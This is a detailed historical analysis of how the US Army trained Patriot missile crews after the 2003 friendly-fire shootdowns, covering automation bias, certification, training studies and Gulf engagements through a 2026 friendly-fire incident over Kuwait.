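The board objected that Patriot training consisted of "rote drills" and neglected "the exercise of high-level judgment". Drills suit tasks such as packing up a battery's equipment, moving it and setting it up again, where the steps come in a fixed order and the crew only has to perform them quickly and correctly. In an air battle, the next step depends on what has just happened, and several sequences can lead to the same good result. But the Army taught and tested both kinds of work in much the same way, as lists of tasks with a standard for each. Hawley and colleagues thought a trainee could pass every task on the list and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle.

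The "limited standard" was Table VIII, the entry-level qualification for a Patriot crew. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that interviewees around Fort Bliss compared it to a learner's permit. A crew at this level could handle a battle in which everything was what it appeared to be. The board was therefore criticising the standard itself, and a crew that had fully met it could still be unprepared for Iraq.

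The board also accused Patriot's developers and users of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Hawley sums up the culture of Patriot units after the Gulf War as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in the most important seats in the battery's engagement control station and the battalion's control post, where they were supposed to notice when the computer was wrong.

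The Defense Science Board also called for changes in training, but almost everything public about its views on the subject comes from passages chosen by Hawley's team, which was campaigning for reform.

### Why people are poor monitors

Operators of an automated system spend most of their time watching. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew could sit through shift after shift without a missile to engage. People are bad at vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events during a long watch.

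Even an alert operator can fall into automation bias, accepting a machine's recommendation without examining it. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which people checked the underlying information less carefully when the automation gave them a decision. The same research found that the more reliable the automation was, the more harm it did when it failed. An operator who has checked the computer a thousand times and always found it right comes to see checking as wasted effort.

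Monitoring can also erode situation awareness, which means noticing what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A missile symbol on a Patriot screen shows the operator the computer's conclusion but little of the evidence for it. To judge whether a missile is plausible, the crew needs to know, for example, where friendly aircraft are flying and whether another kind of sensor detected a launch. The psychologist Gary Klein, whose work the team used heavily, argued that software that filters information can hide the cues experts rely on and keep beginners from learning them.

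Engineers automate a task because a computer can do it better than a person, but they leave a person in place to catch the computer's mistakes. That person has to understand both the task and how the computer goes wrong. Automation can therefore make an operator's training longer and harder, although Patriot's developers had expected it to reduce the need for training.

The team wanted crews' trust in Patriot to vary with the circumstances. A crew might reasonably accept a missile track coming from the direction of known enemy launchers, but look harder at one that appears among returning friendly aircraft. Teaching crews a general distrust of Patriot would not have helped, because it was right about most of the missiles it reported and a crew that doubted everything would let real ones through. According to research the team cited, people can manage imperfect automation if someone tells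 them beforehand how it fails. The Army would first have to test Patriot's software to the point of failure, and then be "brutally honest" with crews about the results.

Hawley and colleagues were not certain this would work. They wrote that even well-prepared operators might be unable to tell in practice when to trust the system, and that the question needed much more research. Their doubt is serious because Patriot crews may have only seconds to decide.

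### Expertise instead of drill

The programme that the team set out in 2006 and 2007 aimed to develop expertise, which they defined as consistently superior performance on the tasks that make up a job. It relied on Klein's finding that experts under time pressure recognise a familiar pattern, recall what to do about it and quickly imagine how that action would turn out. Military textbooks instead describe listing the options, scoring each one and choosing the best. A crew that has only practised against real missiles has just one pattern for a missile symbol and one response to it.

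Hawley and Mares divided training into two stages. Crews would first practise ordinary air battles, with few ambiguities, until they had mastered the basics. They would then face situations that their routines did not cover. The Defense Science Board had recommended the same thing in its classified report, which Hawley and Mares quote as calling for "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

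Both stages used deliberate practice, in which a trainee works on particular skills under an expert who corrects mistakes at once and has the trainee try again. Much of the unit training the team had watched was closer to what they called free play, in which crews fought a simulated battle without close supervision and learned little about why things had gone well or badly. More hours of free play could make a crew faster without improving its judgment.

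Scenarios would make up most of the curriculum. A training officer would start with a decision that crews have to make, write events that force them to make it, and define good performance. After about three uses, trainees recognise a scenario and try to beat it instead of learning from it, so a crew that ran one scenario a week would need about 17 new ones a year.

The team warned against simply copying the events of 2003 into the simulator. Those events were only a few of many possible surprises, and crews that rehearsed them often enough would come to treat them as another drill. Those crews would look for the false missile near Karbala and miss a different problem.

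After each exercise the instructor would hold an after-action review, a discussion of what happened and why. Hawley and colleagues wanted instructors to explain why each decision was right or wrong, because replaying events does not change how a trainee thinks. A crew that holds its fire on a friendly aircraft because the officer was too slow to act needs correcting as much as one that fired, even though the result was right.

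### One false track, taught two ways

This invented exercise uses the elements of the F/A-18 shootdown. A simulated battery is protecting an infantry division while two friendly fighters fly home overhead. A ballistic missile symbol appears close to one of the fighters, and the display shows 40 seconds to impact. The track was created by electronic interference, and there is no missile.

In a drill, the instructor has already announced a missile attack. The tactical control assistant calls out the track. The officer confirms the symbol, checks that a launcher is ready and orders the engagement. The assistant carries it out, and they report to the battalion. The instructor ticks off each step, records a time of 12 seconds and passes the crew. The checklist does not include checking whether the missile existed, so a crew that fired at a nonexistent missile, and may have hit a fighter, still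 gets full marks. The crew has practised the sequence, radio phrases and speed it will need against a real missile, but it has also learned to accept the symbol as proof that a missile is there.

In deliberate practice, the crew gets no warning of the attack and knows only that the system can be wrong. An experienced operator sits behind them as a coach. On the first attempt they will probably fire. The coach stops the exercise and asks where the track began, whether its path fits a launch from the ground, how close the nearest friendly aircraft was, and whether any sensor other than a Patriot radar reported a missile. The crew may answer that a neighbouring battery saw it too, and the coach explains that two similar radars can suffer the same interference. The crew then agrees that the assistant will put one question to the battalion while the officer watches the track, and that they will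 decide by a set time even if no answer has come. They repeat the exercise immediately.

In the next version, the missile is real and the fighter is just as close. If the crew waits too long, the missile hits the infantry, and the coach treats this as seriously as shooting down the fighter. Later versions might include an aircraft that has a dead transponder and that the software labels an anti-radiation missile.

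Mixing real and false tracks allows the score to measure a crew's judgment. If all 20 tracks in a set of drills are real missiles, a crew that approves everything scores 100%, and the instructor cannot distinguish it from a crew with excellent judgment. If ten are real and ten are false, a crew that approves everything scores 50%, as does a crew that never fires, and either crew would have to tell real tracks from false ones to score higher.

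However, a crew that has met false missiles in half its exercises may hesitate over a real missile, since false ones are presumably much rarer in combat. The coach would have to tell the crew how often to expect false missiles, which requires the honest test data that the team asked for. Instructors also cannot simulate a fault that nobody has discovered. Even a well-trained crew needs a working link to the battalion and someone there who can answer its questions.

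### How long it takes to make an expert

The team's most expensive proposal concerned training time. They adopted the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice at any complex activity to become an entry-level expert. Norman equated this with two years of full-time work, although at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year it comes to two and a half. The Army took roughly eight months to qualify a Patriot officer, which allows about 1,400 hours even if the officer spends all of them practicing.

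Hawley and colleagues compared American Patriot crews with Israeli Patriot crews and with the Federal Aviation Administration's en route controllers, who direct aircraft between airports. The American figures are estimates from people who knew the training.

| Job | Time to full qualification | How the time was divided |
|---|---|---|
| US tactical control officer | About 8 months | 4 months of Patriot instruction, then as little as 4 in a unit |
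| US tactical control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli tactical control officer | At least 31 months | About 15 months of courses and 16 in units |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

The Israeli total includes a three-month general course for new officers, but even without it the training took more than three times as long as the American training. The Israelis also trained operators only in fighting the air battle, re-examined them regularly, and automatically took anyone who failed off alert duty. The controllers' academy had roughly two instructors for each student.

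These comparisons show that two organisations with similar jobs to fill thought much longer preparation was worth the expense, but not that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. The team did not claim that either organisation had found the right length. Quality mattered too, because another two years of drills would not have met the board's criticism. Still, the gap is so large that the American schedule seems very unlikely to have come from a study of how long the job takes to learn. The team believed that the Army often set course lengths for administrative convenience.

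### The demonstration with the Air Defense School

By 2007 the team had a chance to try its method on a small scale. Units did most of their practice in the training mode built into Patriot vans. For the final stage of training, a facility could connect all the posts involved in an engagement, so that crews could train as they would fight. Its staff often found that crews needed extensive remedial training before they could use it. The training sequence lacked a stage between learning to work the console and fighting a battle alongside other units.

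The team and the Army's Air Defense School set up a demonstration to fill this gap. Hawley (2007), in *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery*, describes a simulator that could be rearranged for different posts and names the unit as the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery Regiment, so the participants came from an operational Patriot unit. The instructors were soldiers expert at the job, and they taught from prototype lessons built around deliberate practice.

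The demonstration was meant to show what training for expertise would look like, test how well it worked, and find out how soldiers and the air defence community received it. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal in 2011 that the results were positive on all three counts.

That is encouraging but weak evidence that the method would prevent friendly fire. The article does not give the number of participants, their scores or the measures behind the word "positive", or mention a comparison group with ordinary training. The people who had proposed the method also ran the trial. Soldiers may well have improved because they had expert instructors and much attention, which the Army could not easily provide to every battalion. A more convincing trial would have tested these soldiers and others with ordinary training on the same unfamiliar scenarios some months later, and counted the friendly aircraft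 they shot down and the missiles they missed. Hawley himself called the demonstration "a tentative first step" in September 2007.

### What the Army adopted

The demonstration persuaded the air defence community to buy equipment. Until then, stand-alone trainers, which let crews practise without the van, had mainly served the Army's schools, but by 2011 operational units could acquire them too. This was an improvement because Hawley and colleagues had doubted that beginners could develop skill on a highly automated system that left them little to do.

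It is harder to establish how much ordinary training covered the lessons of 2003. Any unit that received Weapon Safe had to teach its operators to give or refuse consent, so they presumably got some instruction in questioning the system's classification of a track. Instructors probably also used the two shootdowns as examples at times. But Hawley's 2011 article does not describe either kind of instruction, and the only training reform it describes the Army adopting is the equipment.

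The part of the training programme that succeeded was the purchase of more technology, although the board of inquiry had criticised the Army's faith in technology. In 2007 Hawley had also expected the Army to revise training in its schools and units to emphasise deliberate practice and active thinking over drills. Four years later he reported in Armed Forces Journal that there had been "little follow-up" on deliberate practice, which his team considered the most important part of the reform. He does not mention longer courses, and he writes that the Army still moved operators on before they had become expert. In the operational test of 2009 and 2010, Pentagon testers again found the crews' training inadequate.

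### Why the rest did not happen

The Army was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan throughout this period, which kept people moving in and out of Patriot units. Hawley attributes some of the turnover to the wars and some to routine moves, but "a considerable amount" to the normal workings of the Army's personnel system. That system made it hard to keep operators in one position long enough to become good at it.

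Longer apprenticeships would also have left units with fewer crews to report as qualified. Suppose a soldier spends three years in a Patriot unit. If he qualifies after four months, he can serve on a qualified crew for the other 32. If he needs 16 months, as an Israeli officer did, only 20 remain, and the Army needs 60% more operators to keep the same number of crews ready. A commander with a deployment approaching had reason to prefer the shorter period. Hawley and colleagues recognised this in 2006, when they wrote that units would have to change how they counted qualified crews and that the personnel system might be unable to accommodate it.

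Turnover also undermined the teaching method. Deliberate practice requires expert coaches, and an organisation that moves people before they become experts will have few of them. Hawley and colleagues pointed to Army aviation as a possible solution. Its warrant officers, specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers, could spend their whole careers flying, while commissioned officers moved on to staff jobs and command. A similar career for Patriot operators would have kept experienced people at the consoles and produced instructors, but the Army would have had to treat operating the system as a profession in its own right.

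Nobody in air defence could have ordered all of this, because one command ran the schools, others ran the units, and each had its own budget and regulations. As after the PDB-6 test, none of them had to respond to evidence of poor training. Hawley ranks problems of organisation and policy as the hardest to solve, far harder than the design of a display or a console, and found that they obstructed solutions to all the easier problems. A trainer was comparatively easy to deliver because a unit could acquire one without changing anyone's career.

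The team also suggested training Patriot crews in teamwork, as airlines and Army aviation do, which would have cost less than a new personnel system. Such training teaches crews to share out tasks, speak up about doubts and check one another's work. Hawley and Mares cite research on Army aircrews in which it produced results as good as keeping the same people together for long periods. They thought that combining it with thorough individual preparation might partly make up for the constant turnover in Patriot crews. Hawley's 2011 article does not mention whether the air defence branch tried it.

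## Crew certification and decision training, 2012 to 2026

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Table VIII, the entry-level crew qualification, as too limited, but more than ten years later it was still the only qualification a crew needed to go on a real mission. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) describe how the Army prepared crews by then in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. They worked for the Army Research Institute, which studies how soldiers learn and perform, and its contractor Northrop Grumman. Between September 2014 and May 2016, they interviewed trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School and in Patriot units, and watched battalions prepare for overseas missions.

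### Who sits in the van

The tactical control officer, normally a lieutenant or warrant officer, protects friendly aircraft in the battery's sector, talks to the battalion and other batteries, and usually makes the firing decision. The tactical control assistant, normally a sergeant or staff sergeant, switches the launchers from standby to operate and presses the engage switch. Because these are separate actions, switching a launcher to operate apparently no longer fires it, as it did on 2 April 2003.

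In practice, junior people often filled the crew positions. Graves and colleagues saw only lieutenants serving as tactical control officers, although several warrant officers said they had done the job. The tactical control assistants they saw were specialists, one grade below sergeant, and in one case a private routinely did the job.

A warrant officer in the officer's seat would probably have been much more experienced than a lieutenant. The Army chose Patriot warrant officers from sergeants who had excelled on the system, preferably with two years as an assistant or in a similar post, and gave them a 35-week course. Lieutenants took a course of about 18 weeks, and only a fraction of it covered Patriot because most of them went to other kinds of unit.

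Hawley's team had estimated in 2006 that officers received four months of Patriot instruction, so the officers' course had not become longer and may have covered less of the system. The enlisted operators' course lasted 20 weeks, compared with the team's estimate of 19. The call for much longer preparation had almost no effect on course length.

The Army did offer advanced courses. The ten-week Master Gunner course taught sergeants to design and evaluate a unit's gunnery training, and 72% of its students graduated. The six-week Top Gun course taught warrant officers, captains and some others to plan missile defences and advise commanders. Graves and colleagues do not say when either course began. Both courses produced useful experts, but mainly trainers, planners and advisers, and a battery could still put a new lieutenant at the console.

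Batteries also had no official post for a trainer. Someone took the job as an additional duty, often with little preparation, and taught from his own experience and whatever materials the unit had. Some trainers were Master Gunners, but one was a specialist who got the job because of turnover in his unit and his "knack for teaching". Few batteries could count on having the expert coach that deliberate practice requires.

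### Twelve tables

Crews qualify by working through a series of gunnery tables, which set out the skills that individuals and crews must demonstrate.

| Gunnery tables | Level | Certification at the end |
|---|---|---|
| I to IV | Basic | Basic gunnery, at Table IV |
| V to VIII | Intermediate | The minimum for a real mission, at Table VIII |
| IX to XII | Advanced | Advanced gunnery, at Table XII |

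A parallel scale of "reticle aim levels" measures individual skills and keeps soldiers from attempting tasks beyond their ability. New warrant officers had to score at least 80% on their exams and on a practical test to earn the basic certificate. Crews often repeated a drill until they did it properly, so a pass showed that they had eventually learned the procedure but not how well they would do it on a first attempt.

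A battery needed at least two certified crews, and both were supposed to reach Table XII as well as Table VIII. It needed a third crew to run eight-hour shifts around the clock.

The Army issued a new manual for the tables in 2008, so Table VIII may have become harder since the invasion even though its number stayed the same. That year, a battalion still certified its own batteries at Table VIII after its representatives watched the drills, and it had to renew the certification periodically. Self-certification was a weakness because the Army judged a unit's readiness partly by its certified crews, which gave a battalion a reason to pass them.

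### The outside evaluators

The Standardized Patriot Evaluation and Assessment Reporting (SPEAR) team, from the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, independently certified battalions before overseas missions and other units for their wartime tasks. Its evaluators included experts from Patriot battalions, and retired Patriot warrant officers and sergeants ran its simulators. The team was at work by the time of the institute's study, but Graves and colleagues do not say when it started.

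A certification could last up to two weeks and include several visits. Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. The battalion's control post and several batteries took part, while role players acted as higher headquarters. The evaluators based the battles on the enemy forces, friendly traffic and rules of engagement of the unit's next mission. They sometimes cut communications or degraded the system, and they could add a surprise at short notice. They reviewed each battle with the crews, then changed later battles to work on the weaknesses they had found.

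This training was much closer to the conditions of the two shootdowns than a checklist drill in a single van. The battalion had to sort out conflicting reports from its batteries while talking to higher headquarters, which was the kind of work that had gone wrong over Karbala.

But Graves and colleagues found that even these battles mostly tested procedure. Apart from reordering their tasks, crews faced a real decision only once or twice a day (roughly every other battle). When a crew did badly, evaluators often reran the same scenario or a close variation. The crew then tended to repeat the steps it already knew and could succeed without understanding why its actions were right.

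The restrictions on engagement authority made this worse. For some missions, the rules specified exactly whose permission a crew needed and what it had to do in a given situation. Graves and colleagues observed that such rules replaced potential decisions with procedures. The rules may well protect friendly aircraft, but they also give crews less practice in judgment.

### Training analysis built around teams and experts

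The Army normally works out what to teach by breaking a job into tasks. The commandant of the Air Defense School and the Army official responsible for fitting equipment to its operators were concerned that task lists missed much of what operators of automated systems need to know, so they asked the Army Research Institute for an alternative. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) reviewed earlier research and grouped Patriot's known problems into lack of expertise, skills that fade, and poor communication within crews. It recommended keeping the task analysis and adding one study of how the crew works as a team and another of what distinguishes an expert from someone who is merely qualified. The school approved the plan in March 2014.

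The researchers then applied it to Patriot training. *Alternative Front End Analysis for Automated Complex Systems* (Drzymala, Buehner and colleagues, 2015) summarises the results. The researchers asked crews how they had dealt with unpredictable or difficult situations, because they assumed that experts and ordinary operators perform much the same in routine work.

They found that operators could pass their evaluations and certifications without knowing the reasons for their actions. Crews learned teamwork as a by-product of repeated exercises and had little or no formal training in it, although Hawley's team had recommended such training in 2007. Operators developed expertise mainly through experience, informal coaching and private study.

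These needs did not surprise the people interviewed. According to Drzymala and colleagues, the community already knew about them, but its usual method of analysis could not turn them into training requirements. That is a plausible reason for the slow progress after 2007. A school that builds courses from task lists will have trouble adding "recognise when the software is wrong" unless someone can define it as a task and set a standard for it.

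### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues tried to teach some of this judgment with a computer program. They asked 26 experienced soldiers and instructors which situations require a Patriot crew to think, and identified nine from the answers. Several resembled the events of 2003, including a track the system had misclassified, an apparent attack by anti-radiation missiles, and an order to engage an enemy aircraft whose track had merged with a friendly one. The program was meant to present many such problems in a few hours, whereas an operator might wait years to meet them in ordinary service.

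The program avoided classified information by using a fictional war in the south-eastern United States. It showed a series of still images of a radar screen, with the relevant facts on a separate page under the headings mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time. The soldier chose or ranked possible actions, then selected the facts that had most influenced the choice. In the beginner's module, the program showed the experts' reasoning after each decision. In the advanced modules, the soldier made several decisions before receiving direct feedback, and poor choices led to disaster in the scenario.

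A panel of four Patriot experts agreed on the model answers. For ranked choices, the program squared the difference between the soldier's ranking and the panel's for each option, then added the squares. An option that the panel ranked second and the soldier ranked fourth added four points. A total of zero meant complete agreement, and the program classed a soldier as "similar" to the experts if the total was below a fifth of the worst possible score.

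Twenty soldiers of the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade tried the program at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Sixteen were enlisted Patriot operators and four were warrant officers. Thirteen were serving as tactical control assistants, and 11 had been in their current job for six months or less. No commissioned officers took part, although lieutenants most often decide whether to fire. The soldiers spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the five modules.

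| Module | What soldiers had to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Identify threats and make simple decisions | 76% |
| Intermediate | Rank threats in a larger attack and predict the enemy's next move | 64% |
| Advanced 1 | The same, and decide whether to repair a fault or keep fighting | 53% |
| Advanced 2 | As in advanced 1 | 42% |
| Advanced 3 | As in advanced 1 | 48% |

The falling scores don't show whether soldiers learned from the program, because the problems became harder and the help decreased. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to give soldiers equally difficult problems before and after the training.

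A high score also meant that a soldier agreed with the experts, who were not necessarily right. Some soldiers disputed the model answers, and one said his battery's procedures called for something different. Two became visibly frustrated after giving low priority to a swarm of Harpy drones that the panel considered a serious threat. Graves and colleagues thought an instructor could turn such disagreements into a useful discussion, and this may be the program's best use.

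### What "six of 11" means

After the training, the soldiers rated their understanding in 11 areas on a scale from zero (no experience) to seven (able to train others). They reported a statistically significant improvement in six:

- setting priorities for their work
- reviewing and changing those priorities
- deciding which tracks to engage first
- anticipating that one track would separate into several
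- anticipating the launch of air-to-surface or anti-radiation missiles
- judging the intent of a track or a hostile formation

The largest average gain was in setting work priorities, from 3.94 to 4.89. Countering a wrong classification, the area closest to the 2003 shootdowns, was not among the six. Its average rose from 3.72 to 4.33, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. With only 18 usable answers, the trial may have been too small to confirm a real benefit in that area.

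The six gains are also less certain than they look. The soldiers gave both their "before" and "after" ratings at the end of the two-hour session. By then, they may have underestimated what they had known beforehand, or wanted to be polite to the program's developers. The researchers also tested 11 ratings separately, which raises the odds that at least one would look significant by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.005, and none of the six gains met that standard.

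Even a real gain in confidence would not show that soldiers made better firing decisions. A soldier who feels surer about a track's intent may fire sooner and be wrong. The program used still images and did not score speed, whereas a crew in the van watches a changing screen and may have only seconds to decide. Graves and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say whether soldiers' performance in operations had improved, and recommended following soldiers over a longer period. They had given copies of the program to the school, the SPEAR team and several commands, but did not report whether any unit required its crews to use it.

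### How crews saw their own weaknesses

In 2019, Drzymala and colleagues published interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers about supervisory control. The operators averaged 2.9 years of experience with Patriot, and the trainers averaged 13. Each soldier ranked eight problems by how badly they could damage a mission, giving the worst eight points.

An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9, followed by difficulty in putting critical information together, at 5.6. Automation bias ranked second from last, at 3.0. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily in training that they would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire.

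By the late 2010s, soldiers knew the term for trusting the system too much and understood the harm such trust could do. This suggests that the Army had changed what it told crews since the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

It is less clear whether they could avoid the mistake. People are poor judges of their own bias, and the warrant officers, who generally knew the system best, worried about it more than the others did. Drzymala and colleagues found that automation bias could come from a lack of knowledge as well as from complacency. An operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the radar cannot tell that a track looks odd, even if he is determined to question it. Lack of knowledge, the soldiers' greatest worry, was therefore a likely cause of automation bias, which they ranked near the bottom.

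They also disagreed about mode awareness, or knowing which setting the system is in. Some dismissed the problem because their training covered it, while others warned that losing track of the setting could lead to friendly fire. Hawley's account of the tactical director's mistake on 2 April 2003 supports that warning.

Workload added to these problems. A battery was supposed to maintain three crews for eight-hour shifts, but on deployment operators typically worked for 12 to 24 hours at a time and had to take over one another's tasks. Units rarely practised long watches at home, although the more experienced soldiers knew that such watches increase reliance on the automation. Still, soldiers said they learned much of what they knew about the system on deployment, when they had time and access to it.

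Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to Army training, including teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, training crews formally in teamwork, and having crew members learn one another's jobs before deployment. They also called for standard measures of supervisory control, because existing evaluations were often based on results, such as whether the crew had destroyed a missile or avoided hitting a friendly aircraft.

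### Whether certification tests holding fire

Evaluators counted friendly aircraft lost, so a crew that fired at everything could not expect a good evaluation. In that sense, certification tested the decision to hold fire.

It is much less certain that certification tested whether a crew would catch a software error. If a simulated track is correctly labelled and the rules require permission to engage an aircraft, a crew can hold its fire just by following procedure. To test the crew's judgment, evaluators would have to mix wrongly labelled tracks with genuine missile tracks.

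In the survey before the Fort Bragg trial, 14 of the 20 soldiers said their earlier training had often or always required them to counter wrongly classified tracks by analysing information. Three said it never had. These answers describe training in general rather than certification, and they are hard to reconcile with the finding that real decisions were rare even in front of the SPEAR team. Graves and colleagues thought commanders might have begun to emphasise such skills, but the researchers had not watched this training and could not say how well units taught it.

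A crew could therefore probably still be certified in the mid-2010s without ever having held fire on a convincing but false missile track. The Army could require several such tracks in every certification, but evaluators would still have to penalise hesitation over real missiles. Graves and colleagues themselves argue that a friendly fire death, though a terrible tragedy, "pales" beside a weapon of mass destruction reaching a city or a large body of troops.

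### Partial reform and a new command system

In January 2017 Hawley judged the Army's reform only partial. The institute's research, done for the Army but not an official statement of its position, largely supports him. It records improvements, including demanding outside evaluations and crews who knew about automation bias. It also describes short courses, junior operators and an emphasis on procedure, all of which Hawley's team had criticised ten years earlier. The Pentagon's testers, who had no stake in his proposals, found crew training inadequate in every operational test of a major Patriot release up to 2017.

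These studies describe crews between 2013 and 2019, and the Army may have changed its courses or the ranks of its console operators since then. By January 2025, the Army was moving its air and missile defences to the Integrated Battle Command System, according to GTRI (2025), a Georgia Tech research institute that had contributed to the programme. Crews who convert have to learn new displays, and they need to know the weaknesses of more equipment to judge whether a label is right.

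Heavy demand for Patriot units makes that retraining harder to schedule. It can also disperse experienced people, as happened to the unit that tested PDB-7, and a unit that loses them while changing systems has fewer people to coach the rest.

The institute had tried to address this problem early by applying its new method to the command system while engineers were still developing the system. Drzymala and colleagues reported in 2015 that nobody had yet operated it in the field. The researchers had to work from draft manuals, task lists and test results, and fill the gaps with what they had learned from Patriot crews.

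## Patriot in Saudi Arabia and the Gulf, 2007 to 2026

By early 2021, Patriot units had become the most frequently deployed in the US Army, with 0.9 soldiers at their home stations for every one abroad, according to CSIS. The Army had sent batteries to Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and all five countries had also bought their own Patriots. A Patriot missile launched in the Gulf may therefore come from an American crew or a local one.

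American crews work under the rules, consent control and certification that followed the shootdowns of 2003, so their record is the direct test of those changes. Saudi and Kuwaiti crews have much the same radar and missiles but answer to their own commanders and have their own rules and training. Their record, good or bad, would therefore be very weak evidence about American training or engagement authority, although if they shot down a friendly aircraft, the cause might be a fault in equipment that the Americans also use.

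### An accidental launch in Qatar

In October 2007 the Pentagon confirmed that an American Patriot missile had been launched by accident at Camp As Sayliyah, a US base on the outskirts of Doha. Lieutenant General Carter Ham, the Joint Staff's director of operations, told reporters that a Patriot unit was conducting a training exercise there, according to AFP's *Pentagon confirms accidental Patriot launch* (2007). The missile destroyed itself as designed, and the debris came down three or four miles away. Ricks (2007), in *U.S. missile fired mistakenly in Qatar*, identifies it as a PAC-3 launched by a US Army unit. The Qatari military said the missile fell on a farm and did no damage.

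The cause of the launch is unknown, although the weapon and the crew are not in dispute. Ham said he did not know "why or how" the missile had launched. Fox News' *Pentagon confirms Patriot missile accidentally fired from base in Qatar* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who called it an "accidental discharge" and said it was under investigation. The findings do not seem to be public.

The launch shows that the safeguards separating practice from live fire could fail more than four years after the shootdowns. It is not evidence about how Patriot classifies or identifies aircraft, because nobody reported a target, real or false. Patriot crews practise in the same vans they fight from, so someone may have taken a step that would have been harmless in a fully simulated battle while a live launcher was still connected. That would resemble the mistake of 2 April 2003, when an officer gave an order without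 realising what it would do in the system's current setting. A technical fault is just as consistent with what Ham said.

Weapon Safe might not have prevented the launch. The unit may not have had it yet, and an operator who believes he is in a simulation will readily consent to an engagement.

### Saudi batteries and the war in Yemen

Saudi Arabia has used Patriot in combat for longer than any other Gulf state. It led a coalition against the Houthi movement, which controls much of northern Yemen and fired rockets, missiles and drones across the border. CSIS dates the first reported intercepts to June 2015 and counts as many as 177 coalition engagements of Houthi missiles. The Emirates also used their Patriots in this war.

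The air situation over southern Saudi Arabia resembled that over Iraq in 2003 in some ways. Coalition jets flew out and back past batteries on alert for ballistic missiles, and the enemy had almost no working aircraft, so a crewed aircraft on a Saudi radar screen was nearly always friendly or civilian. Saudi commanders held the authority to fire, and their rules of engagement are not public.

CSIS mentions no friendly aircraft among the coalition's targets. However, the count of 177 Saudi engagements covers only those against Houthi missiles, so it would not include a shot at a friendly jet. It therefore cannot be used to compare the Saudi fratricide rate with that of US units in 2003, when 18% of engagements ended in fratricide. If the 177 were all the Saudi engagements and none had hit a friendly aircraft, the Saudi rate would probably be below about 2%.

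In April 2017 a Saudi Black Hawk helicopter crashed near Marib in Yemen, killing 12 soldiers. A Yemeni military source blamed a misreading by a coalition air defence system, but it remained unclear which system was involved and whose crew operated it. The crash therefore cannot be attributed to Patriot, though it is a reason not to describe the coalition as free of friendly-fire losses.

### American crews under missile attack

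American Patriot crews fired much less often in these years. In January 2022, American and Emirati batteries engaged Houthi missiles aimed at Al Dhafra, an air base in the Emirates. In April 2024, a US battery near Erbil in Iraq shot down an Iranian ballistic missile.

The defence of Al Udeid, the main American air base in Qatar, was much larger. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at the base in response to US strikes on its nuclear sites. President Trump said that Iran had launched 14 missiles, and that the defenders had shot down 13 and let the other go because it posed no threat. The Pentagon later acknowledged that one missile had hit the base. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed this was the largest Patriot engagement in US military history. He said that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base, that Qatari Patriot crews had also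 fired, and that the defenders had about two minutes to stop the missiles.

Caine praised the soldiers for making complex decisions in seconds, which suggests that they, or someone close to them, could authorize engagements of ballistic missiles, as the 2017 doctrine recommends. He did not describe the rules or the engagement mode. Nobody reported a misidentified aircraft.

The defense of Al Udeid severely tested how quickly Patriot crews could respond, but barely tested their ability to avoid firing on friendly aircraft. The Americans had moved their aircraft off the base beforehand and Qatar had closed its airspace, so few friendly aircraft were nearby. A crew that trusted every missile symbol would have done as well as one that checked them all. In 2003, by contrast, a few missiles came in among thousands of friendly flights, and Patriots killed three airmen under those conditions.

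### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Those conditions returned on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A ceasefire in April slowed the fighting, but some strikes resumed within weeks. The war was in one respect harder for air defence crews than the 2003 war in Iraq, because enemy aircraft took part this time and a jet on a screen in Kuwait might be Iranian.

At 7:03 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 2 March, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command's official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

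The friendly fire is confirmed, and the official account rules out an American battery. But the statement does not name the weapon, and "air defenses" can mean fighters as well as missile units.

Kuwait's Patriots were suspected first, according to Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion*, a Bosnian report. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired the missiles, citing three sources who knew the investigation's early findings. Reuters could not independently verify their account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, published in June, also cited unnamed sources who blamed a Kuwaiti fighter.

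The visible damage supports the same conclusion. Video shows one F-15E spinning down with its engines on fire and its vertical tails gone. Tyler Rogoway, the editor of The War Zone, argued that a heavy Patriot missile does not usually leave an aircraft in that state, and that three losses without a death suggest smaller warheads striking from behind. The Kuwaiti pilot may have used Sidewinders, which are short-range heat-seeking missiles. They need no radar, so their targets would have had no warning.

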